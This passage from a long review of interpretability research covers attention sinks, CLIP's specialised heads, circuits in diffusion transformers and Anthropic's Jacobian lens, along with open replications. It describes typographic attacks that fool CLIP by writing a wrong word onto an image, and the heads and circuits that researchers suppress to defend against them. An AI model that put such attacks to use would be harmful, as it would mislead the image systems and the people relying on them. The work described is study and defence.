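Sun, Canziani and colleagues think that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text. When they trained a model only on predictions with at least 1,024 earlier tokens, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 13.0%. With at least 2,048, it fell to 1.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the over-mixing explanation, because over-mixing should be worst in long texts. They also found that raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens made little difference. The length result from Barbero and colleagues could still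 hold for very short texts, since Barbero and colleagues also saw the effect level off.

Both sides agree that a sink lets a head do less, and an experiment with explicit gates supports this. Sun, Canziani and colleagues multiplied each head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1. When the model computed these numbers separately for each token, the share of heads with a sink fell to 4.5%. When the numbers were the same for every token, it stayed at 42.2%. So heads need an off switch that depends on the input. This is compatible with the view of sinks as constants, because what a head copies from the sink can stay the same while the amount of attention it gives the sink varies.

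It is less clear how much models need the massive activations themselves. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that very large values are useful because normalisation then shrinks everything else, which lets the model control the size of its signals. Training failed when they capped activations at 100. Replacing normalisation with a function that treats each entry separately also made their model considerably worse, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues made a similar replacement without making their model worse. The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu, Huang and colleagues' model trained successfully only at the lowest rate they tried, about a ninth of their usual one, and the other group's usual rate was even lower.

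### Registers, learned sinks and gates

Darcet and colleagues trained models with four extra tokens, called registers, to hold these large vectors in place of image patches, and discarded the registers at the output. The high-norm patches disappeared, and DINOv2 got slightly better at labelling the regions of an image. A method that finds objects from DINOv2's internal features improved much more, from 35.3% to 55.4% on one set of photographs. The same method got slightly worse with OpenCLIP, so smoother maps don't always help.

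To avoid the expense of retraining a large model, Jiang and colleagues appended one blank token to the input of a finished model and moved their register neurons' activations there. On the same object-finding task, this *test-time register* raised DINOv2's score from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. In a model that answers questions about images, it removed specks from the language part's attention maps but left the average benchmark score at 46.2. *YARD* (2026) uses test-time registers to reduce hallucinations. Because the registers lack local detail, it uses them to build a degraded version of an image, then contrasts the model's predictions on the original and degraded versions.

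Language models can have a dedicated sink too. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with a learned token at the start of every text, and the model needed to keep only that token rather than four. Sun, Chen and colleagues instead gave each head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value. The massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as before.

GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has a learned number, b, in each head's softmax:

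weight(s) = exp(score(s)) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(score)).

If b is 8 and all 100 tokens score 0, the tokens share 3.2% of the weight and the remaining 96.8% goes to no token. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found neither massive activations nor sinks on real tokens in GPT-OSS.

Alibaba's Qwen team added gates instead. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by σ(x · W_g), where x is the current token's normalised vector and σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average peak activation fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. In a smaller model extended to handle 128,000 tokens, the gate raised the score on a long-text benchmark from 31.7 to 58.8. Qwen3-Next, a later open model, uses such a gate,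 and its largest activation is 38.5, compared with over 1,000 in an earlier Qwen3 model without the gate.

Research on sinks deserves at most partial credit for the gate. Gates are an old idea in neural networks, and Qiu, Wang and colleagues, who cite the studies by Xiao, Darcet and Sun, compared about 30 variants to see which performed best. They attribute the improvement to the gate's nonlinearity and the many outputs it sets close to zero, and treat the loss of the sinks as a consequence of the near-zero outputs. The influence of sink research is clearer in *ZetaGPT* (2026) and *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which both adopt the gate and give the reduction of sinks as a reason.

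Removing massive activations also has a practical benefit, because very large numbers cause problems in low-precision arithmetic. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how activations in Gemma 3 exceeded about 65,000, the limit of a common 16-bit format, and became infinite.

### How far one explanation covers both kinds of model

With both attention sinks and high-norm image patches, a few MLP neurons write huge values into fixed entries of the vector at a position whose own content matters little, and attention then concentrates there. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that zeroing these massive activations did serious damage in both LLaMA2 and CLIP's image encoder, while setting them to their averages did almost none.

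The differences seem to come largely from which tokens can attend to which. In an ordinary language model, every later token can attend to the first, which makes it a convenient sink. In an image model, any patch can serve as the sink, so the location varies. Diffusion language models are an intermediate case because their tokens can attend in both directions. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that their sinks move between steps and often fall on blanks or placeholder tokens, much as high-norm patches fall on plain background.

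The same difference limits the memory account. The first token of an ordinary language model can attend only to itself, so it can't collect information about the text that follows, whereas the classifiers show that a high-norm patch does collect information about the whole image. Models that combine vision and language can have both kinds of sink. *BOS Summary* (2026) reports that some sinks on image patches come from the image encoder and others arise in the language layers.

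Softmax can't be the whole explanation for images, however. DINO and MAE are both vision transformers with softmax attention, but the original DINO has no high-norm patches, and Sun, Chen and colleagues found no massive activations in MAE. In DINOv2, high-norm patches appear only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of training. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training produce them.

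## Image transformers: CLIP's recognition and text-to-image generation

High-norm patches are a side effect of how image transformers compute. How such a model recognises a duck, or draws a square to the left of a circle, is a different question, and much of the work on recognition has used CLIP. CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, whose output vectors lie in the same space. OpenAI trained them together on pictures with captions. Training makes each picture's vector more similar to the vector of its own caption and less similar to those of other captions. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

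sim(I, t) = M_image(I) · M_text(t) / (‖M_image(I)‖ · ‖M_text(t)‖).

CLIP can classify pictures without further training. A user writes a description for each candidate class, such as "An image of a Chihuahua", and picks the class whose description scores highest.

In the versions discussed here, the image network is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into a grid of patches, such as 14 by 14. It also adds a vector that belongs to no patch, called the *class token*, which collects information from the patches through attention. Multiplying the class token's final vector by a matrix P gives CLIP's vector for the whole picture.

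### The image vector as a sum

Since every layer adds to the residual stream, the picture's vector is a sum that analysts can take apart. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote it as

M_image(I) = P·z(0) + Σ P·a(l) + Σ P·m(l), summed over layers l.

Here z(0) is the class token's starting vector, and a(l) and m(l) are what layer l's attention and MLP add to it. (Normalisation complicates the formula slightly.) The attention terms divide further, by head h and position i:

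P·a(l) = Σ c(i,l,h), where c(i,l,h) = α(i,l,h) · P · W_OV(l,h) · z(i,l−1).

Here α(i,l,h) is the attention weight from the class token to position i, and z(i,l−1) is the vector at that position after the previous layer. Each c lies in the same space as the caption vectors, so its dot product with the vector for "Photo taken in Paris, France" measures how far one patch, through one head, moves the image vector towards that caption.

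Suppose a picture of a gull has only three patches, and two heads matter. The contributions towards "a photo of a beach" might be:

| | Sand | Sky | Gull | Total for the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place head | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Object head | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total for the patch | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Adding along the rows shows which head is responsible for the match, and adding down the columns gives a heatmap of the picture.

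Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over many images. They measured how this changed the accuracy of three OpenCLIP models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing every MLP term reduced accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points, for example from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L-14, a model with 24 layers. Replacing all the attention terms except those of the last four layers also reduced accuracy only slightly, while replacing those last four as well reduced it drastically. The MLPs and early layers may still be important, because the test leaves their effect on the late heads intact.

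### Heads for colour, counting and place

To describe a head in words, Gandelsman and colleagues used an algorithm called TextSpan. They collected 3,498 descriptions, mostly written by ChatGPT, and ran the head on many images. TextSpan then

1. finds the description along whose direction the head's output varies most from image to image;
2. removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions;
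3. repeats, so that each new description covers variation the earlier ones missed.

For some of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L-14, the top descriptions had an obvious theme. Head 22.11's were about colour, such as "A charcoal gray color" and "Sepia-toned photograph", and head 21.11's were about location, such as "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" and "Picture taken in Cyprus". Head 23.10's were about counting, but they included both "Image with six subjects" and "An image of the number 10", so it may respond to written numerals as well as to the number of objects. When the researchers used a single head's output to search for similar images, a colour head returned images with matching colours and the counting head returned images with the same number of objects.

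The descriptions capture most of what the heads contribute. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's output that 60 descriptions could express, and replaced everything else in the sum with averages, accuracy fell from 75.25% to 72.77%. But preserving accuracy with 60 descriptions per head doesn't show that each head has a single role, and many heads had no clear theme. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of patterns they noticed, such as colours, which makes those themes more likely to rank highest.

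In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) later tested whether heads with a clear theme matter more. They took the top five descriptions of each late head in six CLIP models, had ChatGPT name their common theme, and had three language models judge which descriptions fitted it. Some themes fitted poorly, such as "Professions" for a head whose descriptions included an Italian pizzeria and a leg. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, switching off the heads whose five descriptions all fitted cut accuracy on a set of 100 everyday categories from 68.2% to 51.7%, while switching off the least consistent heads cut it only to 65.4%. On a task of naming the country where a photograph was taken, accuracy fell from 22.8% to 10.7% without the consistent heads and to 21.8% without the inconsistent ones. The larger ViT-L-14 lost much less accuracy on the everyday categories, perhaps because more of its heads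 do overlapping jobs. Exceptions included one model in which switching off the inconsistent heads did more damage on a simpler set of ten categories.

*DeAR* (2026) applied TextSpan to a ViT-B-16 model and again found heads for objects, shapes, textures, colours and locations, along with mixed and general-purpose heads. This supports the claim that some late heads specialise, but it isn't an independent check on the labels because it relies on the same algorithm.

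### Removing a misleading cue

If the labels are right, removing the place heads should stop CLIP from using the background to identify an object. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of water birds and land birds with backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to mistake a water bird on land for a land bird. The researchers chose the place heads by reading their descriptions, replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages, and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the model did worst. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in five trials and kept the best result.

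| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Place heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The result for ViT-L-14 is impressive, though removing heads at random produced 10 of the 25 points gained. In the largest model, the gain was small, and accuracy on the worst group remained below 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two kinds of bird. Either the place heads in that model are harder to identify or information about the background also reaches the output by other routes.

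The sum over patches also makes it possible to outline objects, even though CLIP learned from captions for whole pictures and was not trained to locate anything. Gandelsman and colleagues made a heatmap for the description of each image's class and marked the patches above a threshold as the object. On 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn outlines, this method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly. Its overlap score, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, was 54.5%. A 2021 method by Chefer and colleagues scored 69.2% and 47.5% on the same test.

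### Heads that read writing

If someone writes "Goose" across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may classify it as a goose. Such *typographic attacks* are useful for studying circuits because the written word and the pictured animal correspond to different labels, and an analyst can see which label CLIP outputs.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how OpenCLIP models of several sizes process words written in images. They trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, some to name the object and others to name the written word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the model. The rise followed layers with heads that directed an unusually large share of their attention to patches with writing.

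The researchers then removed such heads one at a time, starting with those that attended most to writing. They kept each removal that raised accuracy on attacked images, and stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point. Removing at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on attacked images by up to 22 points. These heads use the class token as an attention sink when an image contains no text. Forcing more of their attention onto the class token weakened the attacks, and forcing more onto the patches strengthened them. This is good causal evidence that the heads pass information about the written word to the output.

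However, a head could attend to writing without encoding its meaning, so Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined the heads' outputs in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They trained transcoders with a separate set of features for each head. Features in some heads responded to pictures that looked alike, such as Siamese cats, while those in other heads responded to pictures that shared only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Across five CLIP models, directing the text-reading heads' attention to the class token improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%. Another version suppressed a head only when its output was unusually large for an image without text, which almost eliminated the loss on ordinary images.

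### Neurons and features

The MLP neurons are harder to study because they write so little directly to CLIP's output. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measured what each neuron contributes through later attention heads. Ordinary ablation was misleading, as it was for GPT-2's name movers, because other neurons compensate. Ablating all the neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer model left accuracy at 52.3%, while removing only their contributions through later heads, without letting other parts respond, reduced it to 29.6%.

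Each neuron had a substantial effect on fewer than 2% of images, and the effect was close to a single direction in the space that images and captions share. The researchers expressed each direction as a combination of a few words or descriptions. One neuron's list included a stretch limousine, a yacht, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. They considered the neurons polysemantic, and used the overlaps to generate images that fooled CLIP. Cammarata might reply that limousines, yachts and pinstriped suits are related concepts. The Bullmastiff is less clearly related, though it might be on the list only because the pool contained no better description.

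Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used cross-layer transcoders, the kind of dictionary that traced the Dallas question in Claude. They trained them for CLIP, for DINO (which learns from images without labels or captions) and for a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. Multiplying the transcoder's weights gives the strength of the connection from one feature to another, w(s→t), without running any image. Many large weights link features that are seldom active together, which is the problem of interference weights again. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by how often both features are active:

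ŵ(s→t) = P(s and t both active) · w(s→t).

Ablating the ten features most strongly connected to each of 50 ImageNet classes reduced CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, DINO's from 76% to 62% and the labelled model's from 70% to 44%. Choosing the features by raw weight alone, without the correction, reduced CLIP's accuracy only to 48%. The graphs also revealed dubious cues. The labelled model's concept of a freight car depended on graffiti, and its concept of a hummingbird on bird feeders.

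They also tried the Waterbirds problem, using a CLIP model with a classifier trained on top. Ablating the features that differed between land and water backgrounds raised accuracy for water birds on land from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for land birds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Ablating the same number of random active features lowered accuracy for water birds on land to 22%. The improvement from ablating background features is about as large as the best one from removing heads, but the two experiments used different CLIP models and classification methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcoders reflect attention only indirectly, so their graphs largely leave out the attention layers, where Gandelsman and colleagues found the specialised heads.

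### Circuits made of connections

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for connections between whole heads and MLPs. For each ImageNet class, they took up to 128 photographs and used software to make a second version of each, replacing the object with plausible background. They then went through the model's connections one at a time, replacing each one's value with its value from the altered photograph, and discarded the connection if the score for the class hardly changed.

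In a transformer trained on ImageNet, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on a class. Related classes shared more connections, so the circuits for two corgi breeds overlapped more with each other than with the circuit for a revolver. Accuracy was measured only on images of the given class, so a circuit that pushed every image towards "corgi" would also score well. Reassuringly, combining the circuits for two classes let the model tell those classes apart.

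Repeating the search with different photographs of the same class gave a different circuit. The overlap, which is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits, was 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 80 would score 80/120, or 0.67. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the model and suggest thinking of a distribution of possible circuits rather than one true circuit. That may be right, but a search that discards connections in sequence could also produce such variation by choosing arbitrarily between connections of nearly equal importance.

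They also found circuits for typographic attacks. For large text, suppressing the attack's direction along these connections cut the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 57.0% to 55.8%. For text in a frame around the picture, clean-image accuracy fell more, by about 7 points. Intervening only in early layers also worked, which seems to conflict with the late heads that Hufe and colleagues found. Early layers may recognise the letters at the patches where they appear before the late heads carry the word to the class token.

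### How a diffusion transformer makes a picture

A *diffusion transformer* generates a picture by removing noise. Training mixes a picture x with random noise ε, for instance as z = (1 − t)·x + t·ε, and teaches the model to estimate the noise from the mixture, t and a caption. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise (t = 1) and runs the model repeatedly, removing some of the estimated noise each time, until t reaches 0. The model usually works on a compressed version of the picture, which another network expands into pixels at the end. The model cuts this compressed version into patches, each with its own residual stream. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, and the patches attend to these vectors at every step.

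### A circuit for "above" and "left of"

Image generators often put objects in the wrong places. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 simple pictures with captions such as "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle". The captions used three shapes, two colours and eight directions. The main model had 12 layers with 12 heads each and generated a picture in 14 steps.

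In one version, the text encoder gave each word a fixed random vector plus a marker for its place in the sentence. This ensured that the diffusion transformer had to work out the relation itself. The circuit has two main heads:

1. Head 2.8 compares each patch's position with the relation word. If p(i) is the position vector of patch i and e(w) is the vector of the word, the score is (W_Q · p(i))ᵀ · (W_K · e(w)). For "above", the score is highest at the top of the canvas and declines smoothly towards the bottom.
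2. The head writes a tag to the high-scoring patches, marking where the first object should go. It does this from the first step, when the canvas is still pure noise.
3. Head 4.3 reads the tag. The tagged patches attend to the word for the first object, such as "square", and copy its shape. This head is most active in steps 4 to 8.

The tag changes what the later head attends to by changing its query, much as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 steer the name movers.

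Blocking head 2.8 from the relation words reduced the share of correctly arranged pictures from 67% to 33%. Blocking head 4.3 from the object words reduced the share of correct shapes from 90% to 76%. Blocking other heads had little effect in either test. When the researchers gave head 4.3 only the patches' position vectors and the output of head 2.8, the tagged positions attended to "square". Without the tag, they showed no clear pattern. This is strong evidence for the link between the two heads. The circuit is probably incomplete, though, since the 33% of pictures still arranged correctly is well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight directions, and most shapes were still correct with head 4.3 blocked.

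The model used a different circuit when its text was encoded by T5, a pretrained encoder that mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's vector. Hiding the relation word had little effect, but hiding the second shape word reduced accuracy on shapes and relations by about 50%, because that word's vector also contained the relation. When Wang, Fan and Pan subtracted the direction for "lower left" from that vector and added three times the direction for "lower right", the objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

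This circuit explained a failure in the T5 model. Adding "the" before the second object reduced its accuracy on relations from 81% to 50%, while the model with random word vectors stayed at about 85%. The extra word shifts the second shape's vector in a direction that the T5 model treats as "lower left", and the generated objects shifted that way too. A third model, with CLIP's text encoder, also took the relation mainly from the second shape word, but adding "the" did not hurt its accuracy. The failure therefore also depends on how T5 changes the vector.

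The evidence from PixArt-Sigma, an open pretrained model, is much weaker. Wang, Fan and Pan found that it had real success with only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. When they hid words one by one in "A dog is on the left of a human", the results suggested that information about the relation was mostly in the relation word and partly in the nouns. They also identified three likely relation heads from the weights, which is weaker evidence than the ablations in their own models.

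### Locating a concept in a generated image

Researchers know more about where large generators represent an object than about how they place it. In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) studied Flux-Schnell, an open-weight model in which text and image patches attend to each other and both change from layer to layer. To see where the model represents sky, for example, they added a separate concept token for "sky", because adding the word to the prompt would change the picture. Concept tokens can attend to the patches and to one another, but the patches and prompt do not attend to them. The concept tokens pass through the model's existing text weights, so the method needs no training.

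If o_x is the attention output at a patch and o_c is the attention output at a concept token, the map is

map = softmax(o_x · o_cᵀ).

The softmax makes the concepts compete for each patch. Helbling and colleagues averaged the maps over the last 10 of 18 layers and tested them on real photographs. They first added noise to the photographs because the model takes noisy images as input, and a moderate amount worked better than none.

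On the ImageNet outlines, ConceptAttention's maps labeled 83.1% of pixels correctly, with an overlap score of 71.0%, while Flux's ordinary attention from text to patches scored 74.9% and 59.9%. Attention maps from DINO came close, with an overlap of 69.4%. On photographs with several kinds of object, ConceptAttention's overlap was 51.4%, against 38.1% for the CLIP decomposition. The CLIP decomposition looks weaker in the same comparison than it did in 2023. Its scores are unchanged, but the method by Chefer and colleagues is listed at 79.7% of pixels correct and an overlap of 62.0%, both higher than the decomposition's.

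The test requires the user to know which object is in the picture and to supply a few background concepts. More importantly, a good map shows that an analyst can read the object's location from the attention outputs, but not that Flux uses it to draw. Wang, Fan and Pan address that question with ablations, but in a far smaller model.

### What is easier and harder than in language

Images make some parts of circuit analysis easier. An analyst can see which patches activate a feature and often recognise the pattern at once. In CLIP, captions provide labels for internal directions, so no second model is needed to write them. In a generator, a successful intervention can move a square across the canvas, which is easier to interpret than a change in a logit.

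Controlled comparisons are harder to design with images than with text. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" changes one fact and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, but an object in a photograph covers many patches, and cutting it out can leave traces or remove useful context. Żukowska and colleagues needed one program to find the object and another to fill the gap. The number of patches also makes graphs hard to read, so Chen and colleagues summed each feature over all 196 patches, which discards information about where things are in the image.

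CLIP and text-to-image models have no equivalent of the next-token probability that every language model provides. CLIP's accuracy depends on the classes and descriptions that the user supplies. To evaluate generated pictures, Wang, Fan and Pan had to use separate software to detect the shapes and check their arrangement. This is easy with red squares on a grey background but much less reliable with dogs and people.

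Text-to-image generators run many times per picture, and a head that matters in the first step may have no effect later. Wang, Fan and Pan had more than 10 million attention maps to search, so they grouped patches and words by type and averaged over the steps. Averaging works when a head's behaviour changes smoothly, but it could hide a brief, decisive effect.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability for vision transformers "still emerging", and the evidence is thinner than for language models. The evidence is strongest for CLIP's text-reading heads, because several groups have found ways to suppress them and defend the model. The circuits for ImageNet classes show which connections matter, but not what each one computes. The relation circuit comes with a step-by-step mechanism, but only for models trained on coloured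 shapes. Nobody has yet shown by ablation that a large image generator places objects the same way.

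## The Jacobian lens: testing a closed laboratory's result on open models

A language model's last step scores every token in its vocabulary, and analysts can apply that step to the model's intermediate vectors to read them as words. Anthropic announced in *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) that a new method of this kind had revealed something like a shared working memory in Claude. Outsiders don't have Claude's weights, but within months they had applied the method to open models with 124 million to about 950 billion parameters. In some of these, it finds intermediate words that the model doesn't output. The more ambitious parts of the claim have so far found less support.

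### Reading a middle layer as words

The older *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This often works in late layers, but earlier layers may use different directions for the same concept, in which case the logit lens tends to produce gibberish.

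Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this by measuring how a small change at a middle layer alters the final layer. If h(ℓ,t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, their *Jacobian lens* (J-lens) uses the matrix

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t), over prompts and over all positions t and t′ ≥ t.

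It then reads a vector h from that layer as

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts, because a single prompt would mix a concept's general tendency to lead to a word with whatever that prompt happens to do with it. They included later positions because a model may represent "basketball" when it reads "Michael Jordan" without being about to say it.

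Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and the vocabulary two words. The final layer's first entry is the score for "ant" and its second the score for "spider", and we ignore normalisation. Two prompts give these matrices of derivatives, written row by row:

[0.4, 1.2; 0.8, 0.3] and [−0.4, 0.8; 1.2, 0.7].

Their average is J = [0, 1; 1, 0.5]. For the middle-layer vector h = (3, 2), the logit lens uses the entries directly as scores, so "ant" leads "spider" 3 to 2. The J-lens first multiplies h by J, which gives "ant" a score of 0·3 + 1·2 = 2 and "spider" a score of 1·3 + 0.5·2 = 4, so "spider" ranks first.

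An analyst can also use this matrix to edit the vector. Each row of W_U · J is a direction for one word, here (0, 1) for "ant" and (1, 0.5) for "spider". Our vector is 0.5 times the first plus 3 times the second. Swapping these amounts gives (0.5, 3.25), which scores 3.25 for "ant" and 2.125 for "spider", so the lens now reads "ant". In a real model, the vector has thousands of dimensions, and such a swap changes only the part that lies along the two word directions.

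### What Anthropic found in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few J-lens directions the *J-space*. They argue that, from about a third of the way through Claude's layers until shortly before the end, it works like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available to many processes in the brain at once. Their claims are about what the model can do with the J-space's contents, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

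One claim is that Claude can report these contents. When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and name it, the lens ranked "Soccer" highly just before the answer, and swapping in "Rugby" made Claude say "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the top five answers 88% of the time. To test whether any vector for a concept would work, the researchers derived another from Claude's activations when it was asked to talk about the concept, and split that vector into two parts. The part that 16 J-lens directions could express carried only 6–7% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it succeeded 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded 5% of the time.

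Claude can also change the contents on instruction. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and "orange" topped the readout halfway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Telling Claude to ignore a concept worked imperfectly, since the concept still appeared more often than when they gave no instruction.

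The claim most relevant to circuits is that Claude uses the J-space for silent reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" along the way. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". On 50 two-step questions, swapping the hidden step made the answer that matched the new step the top choice 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step also took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction simply contains some of "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

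The same swap worked on different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But over 16 question types, such swaps gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between number words worked worst.

### How much follows from training

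A sceptic can reply that this structure is to be expected in a network trained to predict text. A language model produces only tokens, so its intermediate computations must eventually affect token scores, and a format close to the vocabulary is convenient for passing results between layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, and predict that language models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

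Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the paper, expands on the argument in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026). A model that takes several steps in one pass must store the intermediate results in the residual stream. If many circuits write "basketball" and many others read it, a shared direction is efficient, and training would tend to pull that direction towards the one that makes the model output the word. Nanda finds the evidence for such a working memory compelling but has no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

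This argument explains the finding more than it refutes it, but it weakens the brain analogy, because a simpler account predicts many of the same results. Some of the findings are also built into the method. It selects directions by their average effect on the output, so it is not very surprising that changing them changes the output, or that later MLPs amplify them more than other directions.

One experiment is hard to explain if the J-lens merely finds powerful ways to change the output. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If the swap worked only by strongly affecting the output, it should have disturbed the continuation too. The experiment used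 only eight passages, but it supports the idea that some tasks depend on the J-space while others use the same information without going through it.

### Repeating the experiments on Qwen and GPT-2

Anthropic published code and prompts, and gave Nanda an advance draft. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia used 25 prompts to fit a J-lens to the open model Qwen3.6-27B, and repeated several of the experiments.

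| Experiment | Result in Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word that the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Finding the English word behind an answer in another language | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Finding the correct spelling of a misspelled word | Replicated |
| Swapping the hidden step in a two-step question | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better |
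| Finding planned rhymes and intermediate sums | Failed |

The result on two-step questions matters most, because the order of the two swaps ruled out the simpler explanation in Claude. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related. The failures on rhymes and sums could also come from experimental mistakes or a weaker model. The swaps of Texas for California in Gemma showed that open models take hidden steps on some questions, but this replication doesn't establish that Qwen's hidden steps pass through the J-space.

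The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, and Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases. On ambiguous text, such as a line that might be prose or verse, the lens showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does it mean". When Nanda and his colleagues steered the model away from these tokens, it recognised puns and other wordplay less often, although ablating them had little effect. Nanda considers this new finding preliminary.

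*J-Lens* (2026), by a self-described beginner, reported that the method failed on GPT-2. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worse at predicting the next token, but they did not want it to be good at this. On a question about the colour of the fourth planet, a lens trained to predict the output shows "red" from early on and misses the unspoken step, "Mars". The GPT-2 test also found that the J-lens did worse on the next five tokens, which is harder to explain because its average includes later positions. Neither test looked for an unspoken step, so whether models this small have a J-space remains open.

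### Six experiments run by an AI agent

Elie Bakouch's *J-space, open models* reports experiments that Anthropic's model Fable ran on a computing cluster with little supervision, because Bakouch had questions about the J-space but not the time to investigate them. It opens by warning that everything after the opening message is "vibe coded", that Bakouch is not an expert in the field, and that the experimental design may not make sense to someone who is. Bakouch did spend time understanding the results and discussing the design with Fable, but the results are best read as leads.

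The first experiment measured how long a small change at one layer keeps affecting the output. If the middle layers act as memory, a change there should last longer than a change elsewhere. In six models, the agent fitted a separate matrix for each distance between the changed token and the affected one. On 128-token texts, the effect of a change in a middle layer barely faded between 12 and 96 tokens later, mostly because the texts were so short. On 4,096-token texts, the effect at 96 tokens in a Qwen model was 26% of the effect at 12, down from 56% on the 128-token texts, and it kept falling with distance. Changes in early layers lasted longest, followed by changes in the middle layers and then the last layers.

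This counts against a literal reading of "holding in mind", but less against Anthropic's account, because attention lets a transformer look up an earlier position at any later point. Gurnee and colleagues make this point when they compare Claude with people, who have to keep a thought active or lose it.

The other five experiments cover training, transfer between models, size, the choice of text and mixture-of-experts models. To compare lenses, the agent used two measures. The first begins with a matrix V that has one row for each of 4,096 common tokens, containing that token's J-lens direction. The table K = V · Vᵀ records how much each pair of directions has in common, and the similarity of lenses A and B is the cosine between their tables:

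CKA(A, B) = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ · ‖K_B‖).

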